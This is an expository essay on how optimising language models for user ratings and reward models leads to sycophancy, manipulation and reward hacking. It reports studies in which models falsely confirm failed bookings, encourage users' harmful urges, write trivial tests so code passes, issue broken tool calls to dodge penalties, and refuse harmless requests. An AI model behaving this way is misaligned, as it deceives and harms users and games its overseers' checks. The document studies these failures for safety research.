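Meta did publish a comparison of this kind for a different signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the Meta AI chatbot. All three learned from the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also learned from a reward model that predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, but Meta found that hearts were slightly better than thumbs at predicting whether new users would still be active in their second week.

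Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The models became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one conversation, the most strongly trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This looks more like a fault in the reward model than in the users, who had left hearts on goodbyes because they liked the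 conversations.

The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell somewhat. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

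Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But Meta had not optimised any of those versions for hearts, so the correlation was little evidence of how accurate the reward model would remain once a policy was trained to maximise its score.

Some companies train models on what users do with an answer instead of how they rate it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns live interactions with its Composer model into rewards and releases a retrained version about every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's March 2026 post, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Flattery is less effective at earning these rewards, but the model found other ways to game them. It learned to issue broken tool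 calls that avoided negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since an edit it never made couldn't count against it.

### Simulated users who reward harm

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor mostly reported averages over all their users. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user ratings could also produce behaviour that such averages would hide. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had language models play the users. In each round, the current model held new conversations and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these labels for one pass with KTO before the next round.

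They did this in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medicine from work to sell, the trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on not getting caught.
- In the booking setting, the model tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried.
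- In the advice setting, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying online gambling. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because their method could only reinforce replies that a safety-trained model happened to produce. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

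### Why a small minority is enough

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. This assumption is least plausible in the therapy setting, since many people with an addiction would value an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed exploitable users with users who gave high ratings only to good advice. The prompt included notes on each user, like those from a chatbot's memory feature, and the notes on exploitable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

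Such a small share is enough because the formula for the optimal policy gives a separate solution for each prompt $x$, and the proportion of users who send that prompt doesn't appear in it. If the notes in the prompt identify an exploitable user, the best policy for that user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. A smaller share only means there are fewer examples of such users to train on.

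The share does matter if the model can't tell users apart. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises an exploitable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 6, and let $p$ be the probability, given the conversation so far, that this user is exploitable. Encouragement then pays on average only if

$$4p > 6(1-p), \quad \text{that is, } p > 0.6.$$

With no clues, $p$ is 0.02, and encouraging harm would lose 5.8 points on average. A note that identifies the user brings $p$ close to 1.

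The model can also learn to identify exploitable users from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the user seemed to like red or blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with gullible people. In another version, there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so the model had to judge users by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

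### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data from HH-RLHF and a second public dataset into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, probably because these examples teach a model to behave well in general but don't cover the particular users who reward bad behaviour with high ratings.

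They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Three gave the judge a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale, and the fourth used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error as a form of deception, but it still failed to filter out many of these conversations. For a developer, this may be worse than a false confirmation, because a traveller who finds they have no reservation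 will eventually complain, but one who has decided to stay home probably won't.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering here has the same weakness as penalising sycophancy with an imperfect detector, because training still rewards whatever the filter or detector misses.

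### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two public sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. The scores often barely differed from the original model's, and when only 2% of users in training were exploitable, they didn't differ at all. The sycophancy benchmarks consist of quiz questions and requests for feedback on a poem or an argument, with the user's opinion mentioned in the prompt. They contain no notes about a gullible person with a gambling problem, so they never trigger the behaviour. It works like a backdoor, a hidden response to a specific cue, although nobody put it there deliberately.

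However, the behaviour carried over from the training prompts to new topics and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings. The public tests were too different from the situations in which the model misbehaved to reveal the problem. Adding safety data improved some test scores without making the model safer for exploitable users, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer.

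The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning of harmful behaviour either. When Williams and colleagues told a trained model to think through its motives before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. An AI judge could recognise openly harmful replies to prompts like those used in training, but outsiders don't have those prompts. The judge was also much less reliable at detecting subtle steering.

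### Whether real users would have the same effect

The experiments used no real users, and some of the set-up is contrived. In reality, booking tools don't always fail, and people who take up smoking don't reliably reward the chatbot that suggested it. Williams and colleagues accept this and say they meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since the behaviour can emerge even if only a few people reward harmful answers in a recognisable way.

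This defence is reasonable, but it leaves out how rarely users give feedback. In the simulation, one conversation in sixteen earned a thumbs-up, about 60 times the rate at which Meta's users sent hearts. If exploitable users are few and seldom rate anything, the model would have few examples to learn from. The simulated ratings were also the only reward in the basic experiments, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined users' reactions with other rewards. However, Meta's largest gains came in emotional conversations, and we can't tell from its published averages whether a few users were treated badly.

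An experiment with real people supports part of the argument. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings that participants in the PRISM dataset had given in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those participants talked to two versions of the trained model and to the original without knowing which was which. They rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points higher out of 100. On a ten-point scale, an AI grader scored the trained versions 0.5 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants rewarded sycophancy, but they rewarded specific, relevant content about twice as strongly, and training had also increased such content. Training on ordinary people's ratings therefore made the model more useful but also somewhat more ingratiating, a much milder problem than encouraging theft.

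Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users ranked the models correctly overall but were poor substitutes for individuals. They picked the same favourite as the real person 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed 69% of the time. The simulated users were also far more sycophantic towards the chatbot than real people were, but sycophantic replies from the chatbot raised their opinion of it about as much as they raised real people's.

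Simulation may even understate the risk that users and models reinforce each other's sycophancy. In conversations with real people, sycophancy on either side was followed by more of it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. This finding bears only indirectly on the results of Williams and colleagues, who used different simulators and deliberately gave some users weaknesses. Still, it gives no reason to think that the preference for agreement was an artifact of simulating users.

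Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback or engagement. Those platforms differ from general assistants in many other ways, including who uses them and why, so this pattern doesn't show that the training caused the harm.

### How users rate harmful conversations with Claude

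Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and checked how users had rated those conversations. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI model could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into a view of its worth that they don't really hold, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so a driver who relies on GPS is not disempowered. Because transcripts rarely show what a person values, the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

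Claude models graded 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, which occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Some of these users believed that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them, and Claude agreed. Claude rarely introduced the false belief and more often confirmed what the user already thought. When moderate cases were included, the combined rate of all three kinds of potential problem was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

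Actual harm was harder to detect. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Users in the second group had typically sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). These figures are probably too low, since people seldom come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

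Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where the harm had visibly happened, the share was well below average when users had acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't their own, but above average when they had adopted a false belief.

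Part of this contrast comes from how the study identified actual harm. Regret was a common sign of a distorted action, so those users were bound to be unhappy, while a sign of a distorted belief could be a satisfied remark such as "you've opened my eyes". The difference still matters for the idea of collecting ratings in hindsight, because a later rating would probably reveal a message the user regrets sending but wouldn't reveal a false belief they still hold.

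The ratings also don't show that users prefer the harmful answer to a better one, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may give high ratings to most replies. The safest conclusion is that users don't dislike these conversations, so a developer can't rely on thumbs-down clicks to find them.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-N with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The rate of disempowering answers changed little as N grew, although there were often better answers among the 32. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

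This reward model was less biased towards disempowering answers than users' own ratings would suggest, perhaps because it had also learned from other kinds of data. But a reward that is neutral about these answers can't offset another that favours them. If a developer combined this model with a reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even a small weight on the second reward could make disempowering answers more common under strong optimisation.

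## Which preferences should count when the system can change them

Some Claude users who had adopted a false belief thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes, and presumably meant it. When raters are careless, misinformed or flattered, a better-informed judgement could in principle show which answer was best. Better information no longer settles the question once a system changes what a person wants, because the person can be sincere and well informed both before and after the change and still disagree with their earlier self about whether the system did well.

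### When changing someone pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cases where the system can change a person's preferences. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a system in state $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The best policy has the highest total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps. The paper's dynamic reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects their judgement. The reward becomes $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as $s$. The same action can therefore have different rewards, depending on which $\theta$ is used to evaluate it.

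Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it.

| Who judges | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing scores $10H$. Showing him conspiracy content every time scores $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later step, for a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but influence is better over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). Bob rates honestly every time, but the first exposure changes his preferences, so he rates the later conspiracy content highly.

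One could object that these sums put the ratings of two different Bobs on one scale. Preference data can't justify that, since under the Bradley-Terry model only differences in reward affect a person's choices. If we subtract 200 from both of the believer's rewards, he makes the same choices, but converting Bob never raises the total. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which adding up ratings favors influencing a person even though the person prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. The person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterward. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, whereas influencing the person and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 25 = 25.

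An alternative is to learn Bob's preferences at the start and score everything by those. If he starts out disliking conspiracy content, the system leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a believer, the best policy keeps feeding him the content and draws him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because Bob will sincerely ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user at first approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. If the developer trains the chatbot on those first preferences, it may keep encouraging habits he would otherwise have come to question.

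Scoring by initial preferences can even reward a system for pushing a person into a state they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he dislikes the life once he does. An assistant scored by his initial preferences should keep encouraging him forever, although he now rates every step at −10.

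### Eight answers to the question of whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They say an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. In the table, "unaided" means without the system's influence.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it permits | Where it fails |
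|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Any that later ratings repay | Converts Bob if there are three or more steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Any that wins over the final judge | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Any that serves their first wishes | Keeps a believer believing; makes Derek a poet |
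| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become unaided | Any that this unaided person would approve of | Makes Derek a poet; can't help people develop better preferences than they would have unaided |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that preferences develop as they would have unaided | None | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Any that pays off immediately | Chooses clickbait; makes the system less capable |
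| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer treats as correct | Any that this version approves of | Somebody has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only influence that no version rates below inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. It keeps only the policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. It then picks one of these that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that remaining stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's and Derek's cases there is no such agreement, so the system has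 to do nothing.

The examples are tiny, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. But they also assume that the developer knows every version of the person and how each action would change that person. Real developers know much less, and the examples suggest that they couldn't work out which version to trust from better data alone.

### Where RLHF fits

Ordinary RLHF resembles either the final-reward or the myopic objective, depending on what counts as a step. If each word of an answer is a step, it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the whole answer after reading it, when it has already had its effect. In Bob's case, the system shows him conspiracy content, he becomes a believer, and he then rates it at 100, compared with the 10 he would have given for being left alone. Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy and deception in the same way, as attempts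 to sway the rater before the rating.

If each reply in a conversation is a step, RLHF looks myopic, since training usually rewards a reply only for its own score and not for making the user easier to please later. Ordinary RLHF therefore gives the model an incentive to persuade the user within one reply, but no direct incentive to make the user dependent over many replies. Training on whole conversations removes this protection. Adding up live ratings of each reply would approximate the real-time objective, while using a single thumbs-up at the end would give the final reward objective.

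The match is loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model combines the judgements of many people in different moods, and paid annotators often judge conversations in which they took no part. In that case the system has an incentive to influence the annotators, and users are affected only if the same tactics work on them.

Hindsight ratings are also close to final reward. They worked well in the simulated television shop because learning a television's resolution changed what the customer knew but not what the customer wanted. Bob's preferences did change, so if asked in hindsight, he would recommend the conspiracy content.

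### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's case suggests keeping the horizon short. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if its training horizon is only five. A short horizon also leaves less time to make up the reward lost through influence, which is why Bob is safe at a horizon of two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple settings in which the system can change the person once and irreversibly. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

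A short horizon can hide the harm that influence does. Suppose a clickbait headline earns 10 points of engagement today and an honest one earns 6 each day, but a user who has fallen for clickbait gives only 1 point a day from then on. A system that maximizes engagement over one day picks clickbait. A system that maximizes it over two days picks honest headlines, because they bring in 6 + 6 = 12 points while clickbait brings in 10 + 1 = 11. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for cultivating addiction, which takes longer to increase engagement.

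No horizon length is safe in general. In one of the examples from Carroll and colleagues, the system gains from influencing preferences only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, deliberately contrived example, it gains exactly when the horizon is odd.

It can also be difficult to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how much viewing time it was likely to lead to over the session. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records how long people stay and retrains on the results, it is in effect running a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With accurate enough predictions, that algorithm converges on the best long-term policy, even though picking the top video each time looks short-sighted. Real recommenders don't follow this process exactly, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured how much the differences protect users.

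### Experiments with recommender systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) identified another way for a short-sighted system to behave as if it were far-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. In this kind of shift, the users change rather than the policy's answers. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction, or by driving away unpredictable users and making the rest more predictable.

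Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it. They tested this with a game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. A system trained only on the current round should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the populations now learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged, because the replacement step favoured learners that happened to have cooperated earlier and so earned more in later rounds. Q-learning, a common algorithm, learned to cooperate in three runs out of five even without population-based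 training.

Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated news recommender, where users become more interested in whatever topic they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it caused extra change only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak system might pass a test that a stronger one would fail. A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot retains the most users applies a similar kind of outer selection, though the experiments didn't include chatbots.

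Their proposed remedy was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step so that another learner benefits from its investments. This worked well in the game, except in some cases with very few learners, but not in the recommender.

A later experiment measured how much a recommender's influence harms users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made those preferences more profitable. The researchers scored the items users picked by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They used random recommendations to approximate having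 no recommender, and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the most engaged users, but they spent their time on content that they would originally have valued slightly negatively. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. For the last row, training rewarded all three scores equally, which penalised the system for moving users away from the two baselines. Engagement fell by nearly 30%, a large loss for a company that depends on it. The improvement in the other two columns is less surprising, because training optimised those scores directly.

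Nobody can observe real users' preferences this way, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past clicks and predict how they would change. A penalised recommender trained with this model instead of the simulated users did almost as well. For an unpenalised recommender trained the same way, the model estimated a total score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly. A likely reason for the overestimate is that manipulation takes users into states that past data barely cover, where the model's predictions are least reliable. The experiment was a favourable test, since the simulated users followed one economic theory of preference change and the researchers chose a setting that rewarded manipulation.

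### Taking away the reward for influence

A penalty on preference change also discourages harmless change. Another approach leaves people free to change but gives the system no credit for it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), describe a test for whether a system has an incentive to control something, for example a user's political views. It has that incentive if its score would depend on being able to choose its effect on those views separately from all its other effects.

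Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by changing how they calculate the score. Write $z$ for the part of the world that the system shouldn't exploit, such as a user's preferences. Ordinary training scores an action $a$ by everything that follows from it. A path-specific objective scores it by

$$U(a, z_{\bar a}),$$

the total reward if the system took action $a$ but $z$ developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$. The action can still earn reward through its other effects, but any reward that came from changing $z$ disappears.

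In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it does take the short way. The agent responds to changes in the world without having a reason to cause them. (It also has no reason to help the person out.)

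When Farquhar and colleagues applied this to the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, users' interests drifted less, accuracy stayed about the same and training took less than 15% longer. But the interests still drifted a good deal, because these users come to like whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are mild, and nobody has a general way to prove that they are. The developer also has to estimate how preferences would have developed under the default, and experiments can't fully reveal this over more than one step. If the developer holds preferences at their starting values instead, the method becomes the initial-reward objective, which leads the system to maintain a believer's existing beliefs.

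*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short horizon with far-sighted approval. At each step, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later. The action earns that estimate plus any immediate reward, regardless of what happens afterwards. An overseer asked whether conspiracy content would be good for Bob would presumably say no, and his later enthusiasm couldn't change the score. This is almost the reverse of hindsight rating, which waits for the outcome because forecasts are easy to manipulate, whereas MONA ignores the outcome because the system may have manipulated that too.

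Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA with a version of Gemini that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, so almost any code would pass. With MONA, its training score was lower, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA prevents plans that need several steps to earn a reward. It doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply is rewarded immediately. The system also still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so in January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

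### Whether legitimate influence can be defined

All these remedies treat influence as something to avoid, but people use tutors and therapists in order to change. A good tutor, for example, changes some of a pupil's interests and habits. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

It is hard to say which influence is acceptable. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once she has some energy, she rates them at 100 and −100. Bob's ratings follow exactly the same numbers. Many people would accept the nudge but not the conspiracy content, yet no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can distinguish the two cases.

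One could object that the numbers don't show whether a person is being misled, as Bob is by conspiracy content and Diana is not. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that a change in beliefs should count as a change in preferences, and suggest that a developer could judge outcomes by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct. This seems right for Bob's case, at least where the facts are clear. It helps less with ambitions and tastes, and current reward models can't separate what people believe from what they want.

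Philosophers have proposed tests based on the person's own approval. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off in their own later judgement. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a successful manipulation passes that test, so people should approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's condition to long sequences of actions. It protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana and would forbid a lot of teaching that pupils resent at the time and value later.

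It may be better not to attempt a definition at all. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it may be unethical even to write down a ranking of people's political views for a machine to pursue, and that removing the system's incentive to change those views makes a ranking unnecessary. Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them the same, and that people should remain free to change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. Removing the incentive works well for a news feed, which can be useful without changing anyone, but not for a tutor, which has to change people to be useful.

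Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They also suggest letting people state preferences about how their preferences may change, though their model can't yet express these directly. Such instructions would help, but they can conflict with later ones. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for health reasons, but later tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

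## How optimisation carries the policy beyond the reward model's data

A policy can also earn high scores with answers that nobody likes, without changing anyone's preferences or deceiving anyone. This happens because the reward model learned raters' judgements from one set of answers, and the policy produces a different set during training.

The reward model's scores are roughly right for answers like those that raters compared, but they can be much too high or too low for unfamiliar ones. Training reinforces the highest-scoring answers whether or not the scores are accurate. The policy then writes more of the overrated answers, gets high scores for them again, and moves further in the same direction, so the reward model's few largest overestimates end up mattering much more than its average error.

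*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt, one of which is rare. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has a lot of.

| Answer | Share before training | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

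Before training, reward and quality correlate at 0.88, so the reward model looks excellent. According to the formula for the optimal policy, average quality after training rises from 0.74 to 0.82 at β = 0.1 and to 0.86 at β = 0.035, then falls to 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.40 at β = 0.001. (These values of β are small because the rewards differ so little.) Mild optimisation mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, which the reward model ranks correctly. Once the mediocre answers are gone, the policy can gain the last 0.02 points of reward only by switching from the good answer to the rare one.

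Raters would reject the rare answer if they saw it next to either of the others, so training on such comparisons would correct the reward model.

### Wedding parties, apologies and long answers

Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the language model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. People may well enjoy one such story, but a reward model that scores each text separately does not penalise repetition across texts.

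*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper lists markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases as other features that policies exploit. Refusals can arise in a similar way. Llama 2's chat model refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", which is about stopping a computer program. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) connects such behaviour with reward models that overvalue safety warnings and other phrases of no use to the user.

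Length is the most familiar case. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggest in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may infer that this continues at any length. Suppose it learns from answers of up to 400 words to add 0.2 points per 100 words. It will then score a 3,000-word answer 5.2 points above an equally good 400-word one, and predict that raters prefer the longer answer 99% of the time. Even within the range of the data, length may accompany quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding a poor answer doesn't make it informative.

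Part of a model's apparent improvement can come from longer answers. Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a fixed reward model, and its answers became 43% longer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a competitor's, rose by 10.2 percentage points, but by only 6.4 points after a correction for length. Its score on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, didn't change.

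A larger reward model may resist this better. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the score largely by making answers longer. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Distribution shift may not be the only cause, since a rater without legal training might also have found those answers impressive.

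### Measuring the rise and fall

To find out when optimisation starts to do harm, a developer would need human judgements of a policy's answers at many stages of training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

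The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first governs the early gain, and the second how quickly further optimisation erodes it. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL weight.)

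The best amount of optimisation is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, values chosen only for illustration, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which reaches 4 at roughly 150 drafts. The gain is 0.90 with 16 drafts and only 0.66 with 60,000. In this example, a developer who stopped at 16 drafts would lose little of the gain and use much less computing.

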